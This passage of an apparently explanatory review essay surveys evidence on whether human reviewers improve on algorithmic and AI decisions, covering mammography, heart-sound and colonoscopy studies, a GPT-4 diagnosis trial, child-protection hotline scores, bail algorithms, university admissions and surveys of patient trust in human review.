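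The median reader found 71% of those 14 cancers working alone, but only 39% with the tool. Eye tracking also showed that readers looked at these images slightly less intently with the tool, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47.

False alarms had a different effect. In 14 healthy cases, the tool marked something as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 21% of these cases without the tool and 39% with it, so the wrong marks didn't make them less accurate and may even have helped. The tool gives each mark a suspicion score out of 100, and perhaps a low score reassured readers about something that would otherwise have worried them. These results are early, since the study had ten readers and they always read the cases without the tool first. Still, readers can examine a wrong mark and dismiss it, which they can't do when the tool misses a cancer and marks nothing.

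*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes patients safer only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Working alone, the mammogram readers could find most of the cancers that the tool missed, but they found far fewer of them after seeing its output. A hospital that compares the errors its doctors and an AI make separately will therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors the doctors will catch when they work with it.

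*From model failure to system harm* reports a similar result from a larger experiment, a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The planted errors in Pakistan were scattered among sound advice, but an AI can also become less reliable overall, for instance after a software update or a change in the patients it sees. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026, tested whether doctors would notice. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped to classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Neely (2026) sets out the study's main results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

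At the start, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians about 81%, so their review reduced accuracy. At the end, when the AI was wrong about every recording, the physicians' accuracy had fallen to about 58%. Their review was then a real safeguard, though they still missed about four in ten of the AI's errors.

Only six of the 48 doctors said unprompted that the system was broken, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly. A doctor who notices that a system has failed can report it and protect other doctors' patients. But she can only see that its answers are getting worse if she knows which of them are wrong, and a doctor who knows that has little need for the system.

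*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, which may also make them slow to recognize its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes a sepsis model whose poor calibration hospital staff hadn't detected in routine use. When outside researchers checked the model, they found an AUC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

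In the heart-sound study, one group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and people often propose it as a remedy for automation bias. It didn't improve performance here. In the final block, physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

This is surprising because judging first does seem to make people defer less. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming a view. Less deference should have helped most when every answer from the AI was wrong. But the researchers had also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that final block, so perhaps many first judgments were poor for reasons unrelated to the AI. With only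 48 physicians in the whole study, chance could also explain part of the gap. This evidence is too weak to conclude that judging first does harm, but it also gives no grounds for relying on judging first to prevent errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial, well before chatbots, in which cognitive forcing also failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

The researchers describe their findings as initial evidence. The findings come from a laboratory task that tested one skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Neely also lists as a limitation that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. This seems to strengthen the findings, since a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a slow decline.

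### Good advice that doctors ignore

Experiments with planted errors can make doctors look more gullible than they are, because such experiments concentrate on cases where accepting advice does harm. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied how often people rejected correct advice as well as how often they accepted wrong advice. In their experiment, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the image.

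Rejecting correct advice hurt participants' performance more than accepting incorrect advice did. They tended to reject correct advice when they were very unsure. Marks on the image reduced this problem, particularly in difficult cases with a bleed. The participants' average age was 28.5, so the results may apply more to junior doctors than to senior radiologists.

The experiment shows what the AI's advice can add to doctors' performance. Because none of the three sessions tested the AI alone, it doesn't show whether review by doctors improves on the AI's own performance.

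In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) found the same reluctance among more than 300 medical professionals, whose tasks included interpreting knee scans, heart traces and videos of the bowel. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the advice of a simulated AI that was usually about 80% accurate, and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their original diagnosis 72% of the time. Their accuracy rose by only 3.5 percentage points in the pooled analysis (2 in the paper's summary).

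In two of the six tasks, accuracy improved even though the AI was less accurate than the average participant. A less accurate partner can evidently help a more accurate one, as a doctor reviewing a very accurate AI would need to do. But the researchers compared participants' final answers with their first answers, not with the AI's, so it remains unclear whether the doctors improved on the AI's advice.

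In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that an AI's predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. This was partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own readings. If a prediction and a reading are both based on the same shadow on the same X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions.

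In the same experiment, information about the patient that the AI didn't have did improve performance, and real reviewers often have such information.

### Language models as teammates

In an earlier trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored barely higher than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone outscored both groups. Several of the same researchers suspected that the doctors hadn't known how to use it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore wrote instructions that gave GPT-4 a more structured role. The doctor and the AI each analysed a case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 US physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first.

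| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trial, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor goes first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI goes first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

(The scores without AI and for AI alone in the top row are medians. The other two rows show averages.)

In this trial, the researchers did test the AI alone, and neither group of doctors beat it. The differences between the AI and the two groups weren't statistically significant, but that doesn't show they were equal, especially as the AI's score came from only 30 sampled answers. Doctors clearly did better with the AI's help, but the trial offers no evidence that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone.

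Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the new design. That's plausible, since the cases were identical and the AI alone scored about the same. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and those in the new trial had more experience with generative AI. In the new trial, 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

Among the doctors who assessed the case before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. So the analysis led doctors to a worse answer in about 8% of cases, even though the researchers had warned them that it could contain errors.

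The doctors also influenced the AI. Doctors who went first had to paste their answers into the system, and the AI didn't reliably follow its instructions to disregard them while it formed its own view. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. Some doctors in the AI-first group may have deliberately added different ideas, which would exaggerate the contrast. If a doctor tells a chatbot her diagnosis and asks it to check it, the chatbot may just repeat her opinion. In the same trial, about 96% of participants said that the AI's recommendations made them more confident.

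Results like these have led some doctors to question whether review helps patients. Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, which argues that where AI consistently outperforms doctors, it also outperforms doctors working with AI. For written cases, the scores above are consistent with that view. But a written case contains the facts that someone has already decided are relevant. Doctors in these trials couldn't examine the patient or call a relative, which could have given them a chance to correct the AI.

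### Breast screening with fewer human readers

The evidence from breast screening is stronger than the evidence from any of these experiments, because researchers have followed real patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assessed each woman's risk, sent the lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and the others to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

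*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if its rate was at most 20% higher. Allowing for chance, the rate with AI could have been anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so it met that standard.

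News reports, such as The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, gave the difference as about 12% fewer interval cancers. The arithmetic is right, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers cautioned that the trial wasn't large enough to show superiority (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

The evidence that AI improves detection is firmer. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez, citing earlier reports of the trial, adds that radiologists did 44% less reading. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

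The MASAI trial shows that one or two radiologists with AI can replace two without it. It had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. If anything, the trial supports less human reading, as long as a person still looks at every image.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pools nine studies of AI alone and estimates that it detects 73.3% of cancers and correctly clears 92.4% of healthy women. At that rate, about 76 in every 1,000 healthy women would get a false alarm, compared with 15 in MASAI. Radiologists may therefore help mainly by dismissing false alarms, which would fit the Nottingham results. But the studies used different AI systems, alarm thresholds and groups of women, so the comparison can't establish this.

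Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI as the only reader. The AI found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which again counted as non-inferior. Ciurescu and colleagues still advise against replacing radiologists, partly because the accuracy of AI varied so much between studies that a good result in one screening programme may not carry over to another. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports plans to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

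### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A doctor who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the task for which she is supposed to check the AI's work. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma.

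AI helps doctors find polyps while it is switched on. Sánchez describes two randomised trials of software that highlights possible growths. The detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058 patients. Knowable Magazine mentions an analysis of 43 trials which also found that doctors detect more polyps with AI.

A 2025 study examined how doctors who had got used to such software performed without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

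The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI. Anything else that changed between the periods, such as a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas, could explain some of the drop. Sánchez calls the finding a signal, his term for results that rest on a single study or a weak design, and says it doesn't establish how large or lasting such a loss might be. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then have all of them work without it on comparable patients.

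If the loss of skill is real, it needn't harm patients while the AI is on and working, since the gain from using it is larger than the reported drop. But it could weaken doctors' review of the AI, because spotting a growth that the software has missed takes the same skill as working without it. Doctors could therefore catch a smaller share of the software's misses each year while the clinic's overall detection rate still looked excellent. The colonoscopy study didn't measure how often doctors caught these misses.

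A separate concern is that trainees may never acquire the skill. In an editorial that AuntMinnie quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser calls for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists to work with AI.

### Which medical tasks have researchers tested?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns diagnosis, mostly from images or recordings such as mammograms, CT scans, X-rays and heart sounds. These tasks suit experiments because they have definite answers that researchers can check. Most of the remaining studies use written cases. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases leave out deciding what to ask the patient, what to examine and which tests to order, a core part of diagnosis.

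Researchers have run large randomised trials with real patients in breast screening and colonoscopy, but the trials described here measured how many cancers or growths doctors found, not how many patients died. Some screening already happens without a doctor's review. Sánchez describes a trial in which an AI checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease by itself. It detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of those without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. He found no eligible studies from Latin America, where hospitals usually import their AI tools.

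Much less is known about treatment. None of these experiments measured how often doctors stopped an AI from recommending the wrong drug, the wrong dose or an unnecessary operation. Stopping such errors is the job of the doctors at BetterTogether who review DocBot's plans.

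## Do professionals improve decisions when they override a system in use?

Some professionals improve decisions when they override an algorithm. Child-protection workers in one American county often avoided being misled by a fault in theirs. In a large study of bail decisions, however, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Both findings come from real decisions, which makes them better evidence on human review than experiments with invented cases, but also makes it harder to tell which overrides were right.

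### Outcomes that nobody sees

Overrides of a system in use are harder to judge than those in the medical experiments, where researchers knew the right diagnosis. The decision itself determines which outcomes researchers can observe, which they call the selective labels problem. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant until his trial and a judge keeps him in jail, nobody can tell whether the judge made a mistake, because nobody can observe whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble and come to court. In child protection, an agency that ignores a call about a child may never discover the abuse. If it investigates, it may prevent the harm that the algorithm predicted, which makes a good prediction look like a false alarm.

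Researchers can't simply infer the missing outcomes from similar cases, because reviewers may know things that aren't in the data. A judge might release one high-risk defendant and detain another with the same score because the first has a sister who will drive him to court. Researchers then can't reliably use the first defendant's good behaviour to predict what the second would have done if released.

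Random assignment avoids part of this problem. If researchers show a judge the algorithm's advice in a random half of cases, the two halves should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that this is enough to measure how the advice changes the number of mistakes. Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each would behave well if released. If 600 people in the first half are released and behave well, but only 580 in the second, the judge must have wrongly held about 20 more people in the second half, although the total number wrongly held remains unknown.

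Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, so researchers can use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved if released.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and a worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that scores calls from 1 to 20. It estimates the risk that the county will remove a child from home and the risk of another call about the same child, and the worker sees the highest score for any child involved. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, but a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

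A fault sometimes made the database return zeros for facts about a family that weren't zero, so the tool calculated a score as if part of the family's history didn't exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers had seen with scores recalculated from corrected data. Most were the same or close. The rest let them observe how workers deal with wrong scores about real children, which would be unethical to test in an experiment. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

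Workers overrode the tool by not investigating 34% of the calls that it labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others.

They had taken the tool into account to some extent. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45% of all calls, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that warranted the mandatory label.

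The tool displayed only a number, so workers couldn't see the false zeros behind it. But they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's correct history in the records themselves. They had also learned to do the job without a score. A worker with these advantages can avoid being misled by a wrong score without noticing the error, as long as she forms a view from the file and gives it more weight than the number. This would explain why, among calls that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

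The recalculated score is still only a prediction, so a worker who departs from a wrong score hasn't necessarily made the right decision about a child. The investigators' findings are encouraging, though. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. The investigators may have been reacting to the same family history as the call workers, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. De-Arteaga and colleagues also couldn't tell which of the workers' advantages mattered most. They ask whether people who start the job after the tool arrives, and never learn to work without it, would do as well.

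### Did the workers make the tool fairer?

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, used data from the same county to compare workers' decisions with a simulated rule, under which the county would investigate every child whom the tool rated high-risk. These are the shares of children investigated where workers had a choice:

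| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

When workers made the decisions, black children were about 16% more likely than white children to be investigated. Under the simulated rule, they would have been 36% more likely. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity, which is true compared with the tool alone. But the gap was about the same before the tool was introduced, so workers may have just kept making decisions much as they had before. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since that depends on which children were really in danger.

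The evidence on accuracy is even less settled. When Stapleton and colleagues first analyzed the data, the tool alone predicted the outcomes it was built to predict more accurately than the workers did, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county sent corrected data, the workers were slightly more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate.

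Overrides can also widen a racial gap. The economist Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges in Kentucky bail cases overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones.

### Following children into hospital

Hospital records exist whether or not anyone investigated a family, so they avoid much of the problem of missing outcomes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used them in a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in another American county. Teams of about five child-protection workers could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. Children in the families with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the teams investigated no more families overall.

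The teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, but they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring families. They seem to have chosen better among families in general. Their discussion notes suggest that the score drew their attention to things it didn't measure, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

This is stronger evidence that a score can improve workers' decisions than that workers improve on the score. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because letting it do so would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the workers who used it, but their estimate relies on statistical modelling as well as the trial.

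### One judge in Wisconsin

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, ran what they believe to be the first randomised trial of risk scores in a real criminal court. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to release newly arrested people on a signed promise to return or require them to deposit cash bail first. If the case number was even, staff gave the judge a printout of the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and it includes a recommendation. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and in some the defence described the person's job and family.

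The printout changed very little in the first 1,891 cases. The judge set no cash bail in 705 of the 943 cases without a printout and in 705 of the 948 cases with one. Decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time with the printout and 69.9% of the time without it. Most overrides were lenient, since 162 of the 232 recommendations that the judge saw and rejected were for cash bail.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same cases to compare the judge alone, the judge with the printout and the recommendation alone. An error meant demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or demanding none from someone who then missed court or committed a crime. The printout made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. Nobody had ever followed the recommendation automatically, so some of the outcomes it would have led to were unknown, and the researchers calculated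 the best and worst results it could have produced. Even at best, the recommendation alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did.

A more lenient decision-maker will tend to make fewer unnecessary demands for cash, even without being any better at telling who is risky, so this result alone doesn't show that the judge made better decisions. Whether the leniency was worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the concern is missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if an unnecessary demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. If the concern is violent crime, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary demand is only 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime, though many people would dispute that it is even that bad. The recommendations were not clearly preferable to the judge's decisions under any weighting of the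 errors. But Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear sign that the printout helped the judge to override the right recommendations.

These are interim results for a single judge. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, also discuss how a judge who sees scores in half of the cases may learn from them and decide the other half differently too, which would hide part of the scores' effect. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have missed them. Of 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people adapt to an algorithm over time.

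*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. However, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Perhaps a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice expects less blame if the release goes wrong.

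### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

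To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they asked how many of the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Being stricter therefore gave a judge no advantage, because the algorithm was held to the same release rate.

The judge will have detained some of those 80, so it is unknown how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges by a rota, which was close to random for people arrested at the same time and place, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. When a judge released 95% of the people below a given score, the researchers could see how nearly all of them behaved. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone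 below that score.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it seems fair to assess them on that alone, even if some had other goals, such as sparing a parent from jail. The findings were also similar when the researchers analyzed missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately, and when they grouped defendants by race, age and seriousness of the charge. The main remaining weakness is that the extended line could be wrong about defendants whom almost every judge detained, though other ways of drawing it produced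 similar results.

### Two scores for the same applicant

A reviewer can also protect people from arbitrary features of an algorithm. Two models may be equally accurate overall but give the same person very different scores, so the decision could depend on which model an organisation happened to choose. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested whether this happens at a highly selective American university in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

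Researchers built two models to predict admission, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants should have done better when the officers saw the higher of the two scores.

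The higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by the choice of model, and say that their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants with conflicting scores were admitted, so even one extra percentage point would raise their chances by about a quarter.

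The result also doesn't show that the officers were good at spotting bad scores, since an officer who never looked at the score would have passed the same test. The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Lee and colleagues didn't try to measure whether the officers' decisions were better than the models', because there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

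### When is an override likely to help?

Information the algorithm lacks helps reviewers only if they weigh it well. In the bail study, the better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts available to it in similar ways, but they differed in how they used other information. The worse judges gave too much weight to things that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to warnings that did predict misconduct. In a survey, they also put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, whereas the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

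The quality of the extra information may also help explain why the hotline workers did better than most of the judges. The workers had a fresh report about the child and the family's full records. The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes and hardly ever included a prosecutor.

The hotline study is good evidence that people can guard against faulty data, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a prediction made from correct data. The fault in Allegheny County produced scores that contradicted the file, and a careful worker could act on that contradiction. When an algorithm uses correct data but wrongly predicts that someone will miss court, the file may contain nothing that reveals the error.

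Reviewers might learn to override better if they found out how their decisions turned out, but they face the same selective labels problem as researchers. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who committed a crime, but can't find out whether a defendant kept in jail would have behaved well if released. This could easily teach judges to be too strict. Angelova and colleagues found that less skilled judges detained many more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release. Misconduct among those they released showed no detectable change. Green and Chen's laboratory participants also overreacted to single outcomes.

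None of these studies tested feedback that gave error rates over many cases, and a court would struggle to calculate such rates for each judge. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm, but even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, they usually couldn't reliably identify which ones.

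## Why does a human reviewer raise trust, and when is that trust unwarranted?

If a court can't reliably tell which of its judges improve on an algorithm, a defendant is very unlikely to be able to. Similarly, patients may know that a doctor approved their treatment plan, but not how many of the software's mistakes she catches or how many new ones she makes. If her approval makes them trust the plan more, it must be for some reason other than her track record.

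A human reviewer's approval doesn't always raise trust. People who use an algorithm are more willing to rely on it if they can change its output. The evidence is mixed for people affected by someone else's decision. Human review was associated with much higher trust in one survey of patients, but made no difference to trust in two large experiments.

### Users who can change the output

People often abandon an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, looked for a way to reduce this tendency. In three studies, people earned money for accurate forecasts and could rely either on their own judgment or on an expert-built algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. They also performed better as a result,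 presumably because the algorithm's forecasts were more accurate than theirs.

Those participants were choosing between an algorithm and themselves, so overconfidence may have played a part. To remove it from the choice, Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* offered participants advice from either an algorithm or another person. The study asked 292 people in Switzerland, with an average age of 24, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's socio-economic status. They made 20 predictions, and before each block of five they chose whose estimates they wanted. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles.

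Participants who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the algorithm over another person in 66% of their choices (each made four). Those who could adjust the estimate first chose the algorithm 7 percentage points more often, although they could adjust the other person's estimates just as freely. The chance to make changes seems to matter more to people when the advice comes from an algorithm.

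The adjustments made predictions slightly less accurate. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants couldn't change the estimate and 18.0 when they could. Yet those who could change it were more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. This is a small but clear case of unwarranted confidence, because having control made people more confident without making them more accurate.

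Participants also adjusted the worst recommendations less often, and by less, than the others. About a quarter of the recommendations were at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and when they did, they moved them by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3. It made no difference whether the recommendation came from the algorithm or a person.

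The participants had little chance of doing better. A recommendation was badly wrong when a student did far better or worse than the profile suggested, and the profile was all anyone could see. Participants had nothing like the family records that helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County.

Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts improved accuracy in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's studies but reduced it in Sele and Chugunova's Swiss experiment, probably because the alternatives to the algorithm differed. In the earlier studies, people who rejected the algorithm used their own less accurate forecasts, so wider use of the algorithm improved accuracy. In the Swiss experiment, they received equally accurate advice from a person, so wider use brought no improvement to offset the harm from adjustments.

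### People who live with the decision

A patient or benefit claimant can't adjust the algorithm's output. Human review gives that control to someone else, and it isn't obvious that this should reassure them as much as having it themselves.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four written exchanges in which a patient asks a medical question, such as one about giving up smoking, and gets an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but the researchers told some participants that a doctor had written them, others that an AI had, and others that an AI and a doctor had produced them together. They ran the experiment twice, first with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and then with 1,230 people representative of the UK population.

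In both studies, participants rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic if they thought it came from a doctor alone. Advice labelled as coming from an AI and a doctor together scored no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. In the UK study, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI was involved, with or without a doctor. These differences were small (roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation). The label had no effect on how easy the advice seemed to understand, or on how many people saved a link to the fictitious service behind it (19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the two together).

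Each group had at least 350 people, so a large benefit from adding a doctor would probably have shown up. Langer, Baum and Laux's article in In-Mind cites the study as evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but the study found no such benefit.

Every answer in the experiment was a ChatGPT draft that a doctor had checked and edited. Participants who were told about both the AI and the doctor had the most accurate description. They trusted the advice less than those who believed a doctor had written it alone, so if anything, they gave the doctor's review too little credit.

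Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, got a very different result when they asked 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe how much they would trust documents about clinical research, such as summaries of trial results. For documents that an AI had written without human review, 43.4% said they would have "some" or "a lot" of trust. With human review the figure was 74.7%, which closes about three quarters of the gap to the 85.6% for documents that humans had written without AI.

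One possible explanation is that Edwards and colleagues asked each patient about all three kinds of document, so patients could compare them directly, whereas each person in Reis, Reis and Kunde's experiments saw only one label. "AI with human review" looks reassuring next to "AI without human review", but people who see it on its own may mostly notice the word "AI". This is only a guess, because the two studies also dealt with different kinds of text. If it is right, surveys that ask people to compare arrangements will overstate how much review reassures patients in a clinic, where they normally encounter only one.

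In a German study, men with prostate cancer trusted AI more if a physician controlled it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), a review that lists this study, found that only 15 of the 40 studies it covered defined trust, and that no two used the same definition. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from measuring different things.

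### Is a doctor worth more to patients than a better algorithm?

A reviewer isn't the only thing that could make people trust a system. They could also trust it because it is accurate. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, varied both in a survey of 3,000 US adults. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. They saw pairs of possible visits and chose the one they would prefer. The researchers varied six features of the visits at random, which let them estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a visit:

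| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician is present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
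| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
| Approval by the US drug and device regulator | No approval | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous hospital | No certification | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 points |

Accuracy had the largest effect, as Bracic and colleagues emphasise, but all three accuracy figures are measured from an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which a hospital should hardly be using. People valued the presence of a clinician about as much as an improvement from that baseline to general practitioner level. They valued it more than a further improvement to better than a specialist, which added only 13.4 points.

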